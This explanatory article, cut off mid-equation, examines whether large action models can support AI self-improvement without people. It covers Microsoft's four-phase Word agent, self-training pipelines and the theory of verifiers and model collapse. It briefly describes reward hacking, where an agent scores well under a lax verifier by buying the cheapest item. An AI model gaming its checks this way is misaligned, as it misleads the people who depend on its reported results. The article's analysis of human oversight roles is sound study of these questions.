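# Whether large action models can support AI that improves itself without human intervention

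## What large action models are, and what learning without people would require

A large action model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained to carry out a person's request by outputting actions, such as mouse clicks, calls to other programs or movements of a robot arm. The name distinguishes it from a large language model, which outputs text and is the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Promoters of action models expected early on that the models would also learn from what they do. In Salesforce's *Toward Actionable Generative AI* (2023), the software company's chief AI scientist, Silvio Savarese, predicted that developers would eventually design all of them to learn from experience. In BigDATAwire's *The Road from Chatbots and Co-Pilots to LAMs and AI Agents* (2024), the consultant Pankaj Chawla described the idea as "a self-learning script". Neither proposed removing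 people, and Savarese expected some of the learning to come from human feedback. Whether such a system could examine its own work and improve without human involvement is a harder question, and answering it requires first defining several of its terms.

### From a language model to an agent

An example from *Large Action Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a paper written mainly at Microsoft, can introduce most of the vocabulary. Suppose an online shopper types a request for a navy jacket, size medium, for under $100.

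A language model is a neural network that builds an answer by repeatedly predicting which text comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training changes. Given the shopper's request, a language model on its own can write a sensible plan to open the shop's website, search for jackets, compare them and check out, but it cannot press the buttons.

After a model's initial general training, developers change its behaviour in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples, here records of successful purchases, until its output resembles them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, something scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning can therefore work without demonstrations, but it still needs tasks and a source of scores.

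An agent is a model run in a loop in which it observes, acts, sees the result and acts again. The scaffold is the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model. In the jacket example, the scaffold gives the model a picture of the web page or a list of its buttons, turns the model's output into a click, and stores the shopper's size. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including every page seen and every click made. Running an agent does not by itself change the model's weights, although it may well change the scaffold's memory.

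A verifier is whatever judges an attempt right or wrong. It could be a test program that reads the order confirmation, another model, the same model, or the shopper who opens the parcel. Checking that an order is for a medium navy jacket at $89 takes a glance, while finding such a jacket may take twenty minutes, and a model may show a similar imbalance. A model's generation-verification gap is how much better it is at judging answers than at producing them. If the verifier used in training accepts any page that reads "order confirmed", an agent can score well by buying the cheapest item in the shop. Scoring well on the training measure without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Some designs add a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen after an action, so that before clicking "place order" the agent can take into account that the click will charge a card.

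### A name with a loose boundary

TechTarget's *What is a large action model LAM* traces the term's notoriety to the January 2024 launch of the r1, a $199 pocket device from the start-up Rabbit. Savarese had already used the term in a post that Morrison's *Large action models and the promise of true agency* dates to 2023. Savarese wrote, "I've come to call these agents Large-Action Models," so the name first covered a whole agent, including its scaffold. The current version of the post, *What Are Large Action Models (LAMs)?*, defines the term as "a type of generative AI", which moves the name from the agent to the model inside it. The difference matters for self-improvement because a scaffold can change quickly without any training.

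Rabbit's *introducing r1, a pocket companion that moves AI from words to action* described a model that learns by demonstration, observing a person using an app and then reproducing the process. Forrester's *rabbit's r1 Personal AI Device (PAD)* said of the action model that "we are not sure what that actually is". The device worked with four outside services at launch, and critics called it clunky. By November 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, Rabbit had a second version of the model that could work with any website, and the company was about to let users teach the device new tasks by recording the steps themselves, so people were still doing the teaching.

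Salesforce released a family of models called xLAM in 2024. Its paper *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* presents action models as a specialised subset of language models that act mostly by function calling. In function calling, the model outputs the name of a program and the values to give it (for example, an order function with an item number and a size), and the scaffold runs the program. Microsoft's definition, from Wang and colleagues, is much wider and counts clicks on a screen, function calls, robot movements, newly written code and requests to other AI models as actions. The journal version of their paper, *Large Action Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes action models as language models "equipped to perform actions".

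That definition includes computer-use agents, which work a screen by clicking and typing, function-calling models, and the vision-language-action models of robotics, which turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. The initials LAM can also stand for "Large Agent Models", a term that *From Large Language Models to Large Action Models* uses in its abstract. Action models have the same transformer architecture as language models, as Fortune (2024) explained in an article on the r1, but differ in their training data and the scaffold around the model.

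General-purpose models have taken over much of the work. In 2025 Wang and colleagues granted that GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, could do well without special training, and they argued for a dedicated action model on grounds of speed, cost and specialisation. Rabbit's newest software, OS3, sends each task to whichever AI model the user has chosen, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Rabbit's new OS lives in the cloud and borrows your laptop*. The company that made the term famous now sells a scaffold that runs on other developers' models. General models also carry out tasks unrelated to shopping. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes an engineer giving the company's general model, Claude, access to a computing cluster on which tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. In about two hours, Claude isolated the faulty setting by trying one at a time, then confirmed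 a fix. Evidence about agents built on general models therefore bears directly on action models.

An agent that learns by acting needs people's permission as well as skill, even for a task like buying a jacket. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, an agent from Meta, from shopping on its site for users. Amazon objected that Meta had given no notice, that Muse did not identify itself as an agent, and that its handling of users' login details raised security concerns. The Chinese outlet 字母榜, in *爆火了的Muse和Instinct们不能做的，OS3能？* (2026), treats being able to place an order and having permission to place it as separate problems.

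### Three things called self-improvement

The mildest thing called self-improvement is correcting an answer within one task. The shopping agent puts a large jacket in the basket, sees the wrong size on the basket page, and goes back to pick a medium. Self-reflection is the usual term for a model checking its own attempts to find and correct mistakes. The agent keeps nothing from the correction after the purchase, so it may add a large again next week.

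Keeping what was learned for later tasks is a different achievement. The agent might save a note that this shop preselects large, or store a working script for its checkout page. The trajectory might also go back into training and alter the weights; when the data or the rewards come from the model itself, this is self-training. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, give the idea a formal shape. They write $\Pi$ for the agent system: its models, their prompts and memory, their tools, and the architecture that connects them. After task number $j$ there is a trajectory $\tau_j$ and some feedback $r_j$, and an update rule $f$ produces the next version:

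$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

The designer tries to find the $f$ that maximises total performance over the whole series of tasks. In their survey, Gao and colleagues count an agent as self-evolving if its updates come from experience, persist and change later behaviour, and if the system has some way of exploring or of starting to learn by itself. The corrected basket does not qualify because the correction is not kept. The saved note meets the persistence condition, but if the agent only ever learns from data or on a schedule that people provide, they call the learning "passive". They describe full autonomy as "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm".

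Recursive self-improvement requires still more. In the formula above, $\Pi$ changes but $f$ stays the same, so the agent gets better at shopping while the procedure that improves it does not get better. Improvement is recursive when each round also improves $f$, making the system better at producing the next improvement. A small example would be an agent that rewrites its own learning code and so learns faster from its next thousand purchases. The case that concerns AI companies is a model that helps build a more capable model, which then helps more in building the next.

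Companies use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean different things. An Associated Press report on ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), found definitions ranging from any AI feedback on model improvement to AI pursuing it fully autonomously. Anthropic uses a strict definition, which requires a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and writes "We are not there yet". In a mid-2026 statement quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI said it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems, but its *Research acceleration* (2026) reserves "full RSI" for the end point. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had used a looser definition in 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that he was writing about researchers who use AI to build better AI. By that standard, the process is years old. John Thickstun, a computer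 scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

"Early signs" and "not there yet" can therefore describe the same situation. Turing Post offers a useful way to sort such claims by strength. The weakest claim is that a model has contributed to AI development, which it does by writing a working training script. A stronger claim is that the contribution makes the next round of development more effective, and the strongest is that this can continue without people directing it.

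How recursive a process is and how autonomous it is can vary independently. A company whose staff and models together build ever better models may be improving recursively even though people are involved at every step. A shopping agent, on the other hand, may update its notes overnight without supervision and never get better at learning.

### Six jobs that people now do

Autonomy is easier to assess job by job than as a whole. In present practice people fill six roles in the improvement of an AI system:

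1. They set the goal. Anthropic's staff, for instance, give each new Claude model a small training program and ask it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks.
2. They supply tasks and environments. Wang and colleagues drew their tasks from software manuals, how-to articles and logs of Bing searches.
3. They judge results. When Anthropic let a group of agents investigate whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, the agents designed every experiment, but people had written the scoring rubric.
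4. They design the learning method. It was the Microsoft team that decided to collect written plans first and then convert them into executable actions for training.
5. They approve the new version. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.
6. They choose what to investigate next. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The automated researcher it wants by March 2028 could set its own research questions, as Fortune (2026) reported.

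The first and last roles are similar, but setting a goal defines what would count as better, while choosing what to investigate means picking which of many possible routes to that goal should get the next month of computing time. According to Anthropic's account, this kind of judgement is where Claude still trails skilled people most, though it already matches or exceeds them at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified.

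A system is fully self-improving only if no person fills any of the six roles. Someone has to build the first version, and that does not count against the system, but filling a role in advance does. An engineer who writes a test program is in effect judging every attempt it later grades, because the engineer set the standard of success. This definition is strict, and a system can fail to meet it while doing most of its own improving. Not everyone wants a system that meets it. Savarese holds that people should stay in the loop before any critical action, and OpenAI states that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

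### What "the right infrastructure" could mean

The claim that large action models are the right infrastructure for AI that improves itself has three readings, which call for different evidence.

The claim that large action models can support AI that improves itself without people may mean that they are sufficient. An action model with computing power and access to the world could then fill all six roles without further invention. A single working system would prove this. Anthropic considers it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures can produce the judgement needed to choose problems, and the same doubt applies to action models because they share the architecture of language models.

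The claim may mean that large action models are necessary, so that no AI could improve itself without one. Whether that is true depends largely on how broadly the term is defined. To build a successor, a system has to write code, start training runs and read the results. Any system that does this outputs actions, so under Microsoft's broad definition the claim is almost true by definition. If an action model is a compact model specialised for particular applications, the claim looks wrong, because general models already do much of this work.

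Or it may mean only that action models are useful. When an agent acts, it gets a response that no person had to write. A shop's website rejects an expired card regardless of what the model predicted, and a program either runs or crashes. Text alone seldom provides such a response. This is the most modest of the three readings and the easiest to test, by measuring how much an agent gains from these responses and checking which of the six jobs people still did while the agent improved.

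## How a large action model is built, and what people still supply

Microsoft's action model for Word is a good case for seeing what people still do, because Wang and colleagues published the data, training objective and score for each stage of its construction. They trained Mistral-7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights, in four phases to operate Word. In the journal version of their paper, they set out to build the model from "zero human-labeled data". That is true in the narrow sense that nobody marked individual training examples as right or wrong, but people supplied much else.

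### Four phases of training

The first phase taught the model to write plans. The team collected 29,182 pairs of a task and a written plan from manuals, how-to articles and search logs, and used GPT-4o to put them into a common format. GPT-4o then wrote harder variants. A request for a drop-down list in Excel, for example, became a request for a list whose options depend on an earlier choice. The variants brought the total to 76,672 pairs. Fine-tuning minimised the loss

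$$\mathcal{L}(\text{LAM}^1) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_{CE}\left(P_i^{\text{pred}}, P_i^{\text{true}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $P_i^{\text{true}}$ is the stored plan for task $i$, and $P_i^{\text{pred}}$ is the model's own plan. $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the stored text. The resulting model, LAM¹, wrote plans that solved 82.2% of test tasks, compared with 84.5% for GPT-4o and 0.0% for the original Mistral-7B, as judged by GPT-4o.

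To turn the plans into actions, the team prepared template Word files. GPT-4 matched each task to a template and made the task specific, so that "highlight text in document" became an instruction to highlight the words "Hello World" in a particular file. In the same call, it wrote the full sequence of clicks and selections. Software ran the sequence in Word and discarded it if any step caused an error. GPT-4o then reviewed the actions, the screenshots from before and after, and the changes to the file. The team kept only the attempts that GPT-4o judged complete.

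This left 2,192 successful trajectories, of which 1,757 went into training and 435 into the test set. In the second phase the model learned to imitate them, step by step:

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{LAM}^2) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$N$ now counts trajectories instead of tasks, and trajectory $i$ has $T_i$ steps. The state $s_t$ contains the request, the controls on the screen and the earlier steps, and $a_t$ is the action that the teacher took. The model assigns that action the probability $p(a_t \mid s_t)$, so the formula is the same cross-entropy penalty, written out.

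The third phase, "self-boosting exploration", comes closest to self-improvement. LAM² attempted 2,284 tasks that GPT-4o had failed and solved 496 (21.7%). The team added these successes to the earlier ones and fine-tuned again with the same loss function. They call the new successes "self-labeled" and describe no new judge for them, but GPT-4o was the judge elsewhere in the pipeline.

The fourth phase made use of the 1,788 failures. The team first trained a reward model, a copy of LAM³ with an extra output that predicts a score for each action. Every step of a successful attempt counted as +1 and every step of a failed one as −1, so nine good clicks followed by a bad one all counted as bad. They then applied a reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises the quantity

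$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_t\right)$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the action's probability under the new weights with its probability under the old ones. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates, from the reward model's scores, how much better the action was than expected. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, and the clipping removes the incentive to move far from the old model in one update. The training was offline, meaning the model learned from stored attempts and made no new ones in Word.

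### Where the gains came from

| Phase | New material for training | Offline task success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans | 76,672 task-plan pairs | 35.6% | – |
| 2. Imitation | GPT-4o's successful trajectories | 76.8% | 41.2 points |
| 3. Self-boosting | 496 of the model's own successes | 79.3% | 2.5 points |
| 4. Reward model | 1,788 of the model's own failures | 81.2% | 1.9 points |

Imitating a stronger model produced about 90% of the improvement after the first phase. The two phases in which the model learned from its own attempts added 4.4 points in total. One added 2.5 points, or about eleven of the 435 test tasks, and the other added 1.9 points, or about eight tasks. With that many tasks, the standard error of a score near 80% is about 1.9 points. A task-by-task comparison of the successive versions could show whether these gains are real, but Wang and colleagues report only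 total scores.

The reported totals for the last two phases also count all 2,192 of GPT-4o's successes, including the 435 set aside for testing. According to the journal version, the model never saw the test tasks in training. If that is correct, the totals are just imprecisely reported, but if the model did train on those tasks, some of the late gains could be memorisation.

This doesn't prove that self-boosting is weak in general. The team ran it once, with 496 trajectories, after imitation had already produced the easier gains. Repeated rounds might have added more gains, or progress might have stalled.

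The 21.7% also does not necessarily mean that LAM² surpassed its teacher, GPT-4o, because the two models were run differently. In its failed attempts, GPT-4o wrote the whole action sequence in one call, without feedback on what each click did. LAM² received an updated view of the screen after every action. Some of its 496 successes probably came from this feedback and would have been possible for GPT-4o under the same conditions.

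The offline test favoured the student too. All 435 test tasks came from the successful trajectories, and a model passed a task only if every step matched the stored reference. GPT-4o scored 67.2%, although the GPT-4o pipeline had already solved these tasks. The test therefore partly measured similarity to a particular way of working in Word, which LAM⁴ had been trained to reproduce and GPT-4o had not.

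A live test is more informative. Wang and colleagues put the finished model into UFO, Microsoft's scaffold for operating Windows, and ran the same 435 requests in Word. The action model, which is small and specialised, completed 71.0% of them. GPT-4o, a much more general model, completed 63.0% when it received only text, as the action model did, and 75.5% when it also received screenshots. The action model took about 30 seconds a task, compared with 86 seconds for GPT-4o with text only and 96 seconds with screenshots.

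GPT-4o also judged the results here, including its own attempts and those of a model trained on trajectories it had approved. For the journal version, three people reviewed 100 completed tasks, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's 91% of the time. This agreement is better support for the overall level of the scores than for an eight-point gap between two models.

### Who filled the six roles

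| Role | Who filled it in Microsoft's project |
|---|---|
| Set the goal | People |
| Supply tasks and environments | People wrote the manuals, articles, searches and template files; GPT-4o turned them into tasks and added harder ones |
| Judge results | GPT-4o, with people checking a sample; in phase 4, a reward model built from the action model |
| Design the learning method | People |
| Approve the new version | People |
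| Choose what to investigate next | People, who decided, for example, to send the model back to GPT-4o's failures |

The action model fills part of one of the six roles, as the base of the reward model, which was trained on earlier verdicts. The action model mainly made the attempts, which is not one of the six roles. Self-boosting automated the practice, but people and GPT-4o still decided what to practise and what counted as success.

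GPT-4o replaced a good deal of human labour. Wang and colleagues spent $2,500 on about 50,000 calls to it, and estimate that manual annotation would have cost more than $20,000. But this saving depends on having a stronger model to learn from, which a company training the most capable model in the world does not have. The 4.4 points gained in the last two phases are therefore more relevant to open-ended self-improvement than the 41.2 gained from imitation.

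The finished model had recurring faults. When asked for a word count, it opened the right tab but stopped before clicking the button. When asked to count the words in a document with a given font size and paper format, it didn't check either one. It also confused controls that looked alike. Wang and colleagues warn that a software update can break such a model and that data for each new application is expensive to collect. They also say a person should approve any action with serious or irreversible effects.

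### Pipelines that need fewer labels

Later projects cut the labelling further, partly by having people work on the tests that select examples instead of on the examples themselves. In *LAM SIMULATOR*, Hoang, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce had models practise on questions whose answers a program could compute. People wrote question templates with blanks, such as a request for some detail about some film, and paired each template with a sequence of tool calls that produces the right answer. GPT-4o filled in the blanks. The model being trained then tried to answer with the tools the simulator offered, and received an error message whenever it misused one.

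The simulator kept an attempt only if the final answer matched the computed one and the model had corrected any tool error in its very next action. Once 500 attempts had passed, Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on them. No stronger teacher helped with the attempts, so the results are better evidence for self-training than Microsoft's. On CRMArena, a test based on customer-service records, GPT-4o improved from 62.3% to 86.4%, and the smaller GPT-4o mini from 18.5% to 67.8%.

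The gains depended heavily on the parts that people had written. Hoang and colleagues repeated the CRMArena experiment with the human templates but had a model judge the attempts, and GPT-4o reached only 76.8%. When models also invented the tasks, its score fell to 54.6%, lower than before training. GPT-4o mini still improved slightly under those conditions, to 23.2%, so data made entirely by models did not always hurt performance. In a separate experiment with Mixtral, a weaker open model, removing the comparison with the computed answer cut success on unfamiliar categories of tools from 38.5% to 19.0%.

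The models differed in how much they improved on tasks the templates didn't cover. CRMArena has six kinds of task, and the models had practised on four. About 96% of GPT-4o's improvement was on those four, though it had little room to improve on the other two, where it already scored 81.5% and 97.7%. GPT-4o mini rose from 10.8% to 87.7% on one of the unpractised kinds. A weak model can apparently learn general habits of tool use from a few hundred of its own successes. To extend the method to a new field, someone still has to write new templates and the programs that answer them.

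ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, went further in letting a model judge itself. Its *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that operates computers, phones and browser games from screenshots. In each cycle of its training, called a "data flywheel", the current model produces new trajectories. The good ones join the fine-tuning data, and the poorer ones go into an earlier, broader stage of training. The retrained model then produces a higher share of good trajectories in the next cycle.

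The flywheel relied heavily on people. ByteDance installed recording software on annotators' own computers and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, and novices figured out unfamiliar ones by trial and error. In a second scheme, the current model proposed each action, and an annotator accepted it or replaced it with a better one. The engineers also trained separate agents for browsing, games and other work, then merged them by taking a weighted average of their parameters.

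Other models generated many of the tasks for reinforcement learning. To judge attempts, scripts read the score in games, and GPT-4o compared answers to research questions with stored answers. Open-ended tasks on websites had no stored answer, so ByteDance used annotated examples to train UI-TARS-2 to judge its own attempts from the record of its actions and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts labelled by people, its judgments had an F1 score of 83.8 out of 100. F1 combines the share of its passes that were correct with the share of real successes that it passed. It passed failed attempts relatively often.

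Reinforcement learning with this imperfect judge still raised the model's score from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks. ByteDance suggests that even a failed attempt contains many correct steps, and that the benefit of rewarding those outweighed the harm of rewarding the mistakes. In Hoang and colleagues' work, by contrast, using a model judge lowered scores by almost ten points. The results may differ because Hoang and colleagues' tasks required one exact answer and their judge had not been trained for judging, but no experiment has compared the two set-ups directly.

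The agent $\Pi$ improves from cycle to cycle, but the update rule $f$ remains the one that ByteDance's engineers wrote, so the flywheel is not recursive in the sense defined earlier. Improvement also showed signs of a ceiling, as scores on some games levelled off or fell during training. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* attributes this to the starting model's reasoning ability, not to a shortage of practice.

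### Does specialising in actions help?

If action models are a distinct and better foundation for agents, they should beat general models at acting. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a common test of this, has 369 tasks on real operating systems, with scripts that check the results. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12%. OSWorld-Verified, a July 2025 revision, corrected faulty tasks. Its maintainers call a model specialised if its developers trained it specifically to operate computers, and general if computer use is one of its many abilities.

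General models now have the highest scores on OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results up to 7 August 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as completing 86.0% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 as completing 83.4%. The best specialised model, H Company's Holo3, completed 80.4%. ByteDance's specialised model UI-TARS-2 completed 53.1%, and two months later the company's general model Seed-1.8 completed 61.9%.

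General models have not always led. Holo3's result in April 2026 was more than seven points above any general-model result the maintainers had verified, and no general model overtook it until July. *UI-Mate* (2026) is even stronger evidence for specialisation. It describes a specialised model with 27 billion weights that scored 77.0%, close to the 78.7% scored by OpenAI's general GPT-5.5 and above the 73.1% scored by Kimi K2.6, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

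In *ComputerSD* (2026), a specialised model with eight billion weights scored 41.3% and a general model of the same size scored 33.8%, so size does not explain the gap. The gap was still about eight points after both models had received the same further training. A newer general model with nine billion weights scored 41.8%, although it could take twice as many steps. These results suggest that action training helps a small model, but that a newer generation of general models can close the gap.

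Specialised models can also do badly on unfamiliar tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested agents on a different set of desktop tasks. EvoCUA-8B, the specialised model from the equal-size comparison, fell from a reported 46.1% on OSWorld to 10.9%, and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, another small computer-use model, fell from 52.3% to 5.7%. The general models GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 completed 68.3% and 58.8% of the new tasks, but they were far larger, so size may explain much of the difference. The small models' OSWorld scores were a poor guide to their performance on the new tasks, which matters because a system meant to keep improving has to cope with tasks its developers did not foresee.

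*OS-SPEAR* (2026) ranked agents on safety, efficiency and robustness as well as performance, and the top eight were all specialised. It also found that the models that were cheapest to run tended to be less safe and less robust. The strongest case for specialisation is the one Wang and colleagues made, that a specialised model can do a known job quickly and cheaply.

The distinction between general and specialised models is also unclear. OSWorld's maintainers list EvoCUA-8B as general, while *ComputerSD* lists it as specialised. General models may well have been trained extensively on computer tasks. If so, the leaderboard compares narrow training with broad training and does not show how models perform without any training on actions. The results suggest that training on actions helps, but they give little reason to think that self-improvement requires a separate class of action models.

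Neither kind of model is reliable over long stretches of work. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In July the best agent fully completed 20.6% of them, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). Leading agents had already passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified by then. Steel's later count, which mixes developers' own results with outside tests, puts the best full-completion rate at 32.0%. Partial scores, which give credit for each checkpoint passed, exceed 75%. Agents on these tasks lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives midway and skip verification, much as Microsoft's model counted the words without first checking the font.

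## Theory: what a system can learn from its own output

In the self-boosting phase of Microsoft's project, the action model trained on 496 of its own successful attempts. The model had already produced them, so the training could only make successful behaviour more common. Theorists have worked out how much this kind of selection can improve a model, and the limit depends mostly on the verifier.

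### What filtering adds

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generation-verification gap a definition that researchers can measure. Let $f$ be the model that produces answers and $J(f)$ its average score on a task. A verifier $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, and a rule $w$ turns the score into a weight, in the simplest case 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The weighted answers form a new distribution, $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$, and the gap is the amount by which it beats the old one:

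$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

In self-improvement the same model plays both parts, so $g = f$. If fine-tuning then reproduces the quality of the filtered answers to within an error $\varepsilon$, the next model is better by at least the gap minus that error:

$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \geq \text{gap}(f_t, f_t) - \varepsilon$$

A model can learn from its own output only if its answers to the same question vary in quality, the verifier can distinguish the better answers from the worse, and training copies the filtered answers faithfully.

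When a verifier filters a model's attempts at hard tasks, the accuracy of the kept data depends much more on how rarely the verifier accepts wrong attempts than on how many right ones it accepts. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and its verifier accepts 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier keeps 180 of the 200 right ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 69% of the kept data is right. On harder tasks, where the model succeeds 2% of the time, the same verifier keeps 18 right attempts and 98 wrong ones, so only 16% of the kept data is right. Cutting false acceptances from 10% to 1% would raise that share to 65%, while accepting every right attempt but still 10% of wrong ones would raise it only to 17%.

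Cleaner data does not guarantee a better model. If the model has a 20% chance of solving each task, the gap is 49 points, and perfect fine-tuning would raise its success rate from 20% to 69%. If it instead always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, the kept data is still 69% right, but the gap is zero because no task has both right and wrong attempts to choose between.

Further rounds may not bring the same gain either. If the verifier makes new random mistakes each round, a second round lifts the 69% to 95%. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, the second round removes nothing and the model stays at 69%. Song and colleagues' results look more like the second case. They repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights on the models' own answers to school mathematics problems, and the gap almost vanished within two or three rounds at every size. The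 smallest model's single answers improved, but it became less likely to get at least one of many attempts right. Song and colleagues suspect that the model was discarding rare correct answers because it could not recognise them.

On trivia questions, filtering improved the results of Qwen-2 models by less than one point, presumably because a model that has not learned a fact cannot recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% and filtering added 17 points, while smaller models in the same family gained essentially nothing. Current models can probably check far more of their own work than these older ones, but the explanation for the trivia result applies to them too.

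### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explained what a model can gain from its own verdicts alone. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the answers it already rates most highly. Most of their theory uses a very simple rating, the probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ that the original model assigns to a complete answer $y$ to the question $x$. The sharpened model $\hat{\pi}$ should return the answer with the highest rating:

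$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\ \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

A model doesn't automatically produce its most likely whole answer, because it writes one piece of text at a time. In a two-word answer, for example, the first word might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, three second words are equally likely, but after B, one second word has probability 0.9. Choosing the most likely word at each step gives an answer that begins with A and has probability 0.2, but the most likely whole answer begins with B and has probability 0.36. The model can easily calculate the probability of an answer it is given, but finding the most likely one takes a search. For long answers, this search is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast on every instance.

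Sharpening does the search in advance. The model samples many answers to each question, keeps the one it rates highest, and trains on it, so that later it can give that answer straight away. The cost depends on how often the best-rated answer, $y^\star(x)$, turns up in the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, averaged over questions:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

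The coefficient is $1/0.36$, or about 2.8, in the two-word example, and a million for an answer that appears once in a million samples. They proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. A reinforcement learning method that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this limit, and in some cases needs exponentially fewer samples, but only if the family of models has a convenient mathematical structure.

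In practice, the gains from sharpening varied widely. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Phi-3.5-Mini on the likeliest of 50 answers it had generated to each problem. Compared with picking the likeliest word at each step, this raised accuracy by 19% in relative terms on a set of hard mathematics problems, but by only 2% on easier ones. With some other models and tasks, choosing likelier answers lowered accuracy, partly because short answers tend to have high probabilities and leave out the reasoning. Sharpening helps when a model gives correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones, but when the likeliest answer is a common misconception, it makes the model repeat that misconception more consistently.

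### The closed-system argument

An old result in information theory seems to rule out anything more ambitious. Let $W$ stand for the facts about the world, $Q_t$ for the current model, and $Q_{t+1}$ for a successor trained only on the output of $Q_t$. Mutual information, written $I$, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. The data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(W; Q_{t+1}) \leq I(W; Q_t)$$

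A successor trained only on its predecessor's output can hold no more information about the world than its predecessor, just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't recover a detail the first copy lost.

A successor trained on a finite sample of a model's output usually holds less information than the model did. Suppose a model mentions a rare fact in one answer out of 1,000, and its successor learns from 1,000 answers. There is a 37% chance none contains the fact. A successor that reproduces its training data exactly will then never mention it, and neither will any later generation. Variety also shrinks. If each generation fits a bell curve to 100 samples from the previous one, using the standard maximum-likelihood method, the variance falls on average by 1% a generation and by almost two-thirds after 100 generations. Researchers call this degradation model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model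 Collapse* (2025) describes the end state of the bell-curve example, in which every sample is the same number. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic (model-generated) data.

The loop in these results replaces the old data at every step, but a developer can keep that data. When the experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it, collapse no longer occurred. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites later work arguing that accumulating data only delays the problem and that each round may need fresh real data. The dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* defines it as error that grows without limit, while a stricter definition could include any lasting loss compared with training on real data. Avoiding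 collapse under either definition is not enough to make a system improve.

Another reply is that the inequality counts information but ignores how hard that information is to use. A sudoku puzzle with one solution already contains that solution, so working it out adds no information in this sense, though it does help the person doing the puzzle. Huang and colleagues accept that self-training creates no information, but argue that it moves knowledge into a form that takes less computation to reach. The essayist Gwern Branwen writes in *ai cannibalism* that the inequality "means much less than meets the eye", and adds that selection by an outsider does bring in information. A person who picks the best of 1,024 samples contributes up to 10 bits.

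Nobody has measured how much useful knowledge is implicit in a large model. For a game such as Go it can be enormous, because the rules determine the best move in every position. But the model does not contain the rules of a shop's website, and it cannot derive next week's prices by reasoning.

### Zenil's theorem and the answers to it

At King's College London, Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, tried to turn model collapse into a general argument against runaway self-improvement. Each new model in the analysis learns from a mixture

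$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t) Q_t$$

where $P$ is the true distribution of data, $Q_t$ is the current model's output, and $\alpha_t$ is the share of the training signal whose correctness does not depend on the model. The theorem holds that the models degenerate if $\alpha_t$ shrinks to zero. The first version of the paper then argued that a fully autonomous system is one in which $\alpha_t$ does shrink to zero, so that autonomy leads to collapse.

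One equation in the paper follows the average of the model's output, $\mu_t$:

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\mu_t + \alpha_t \mu_P + \xi_t$$

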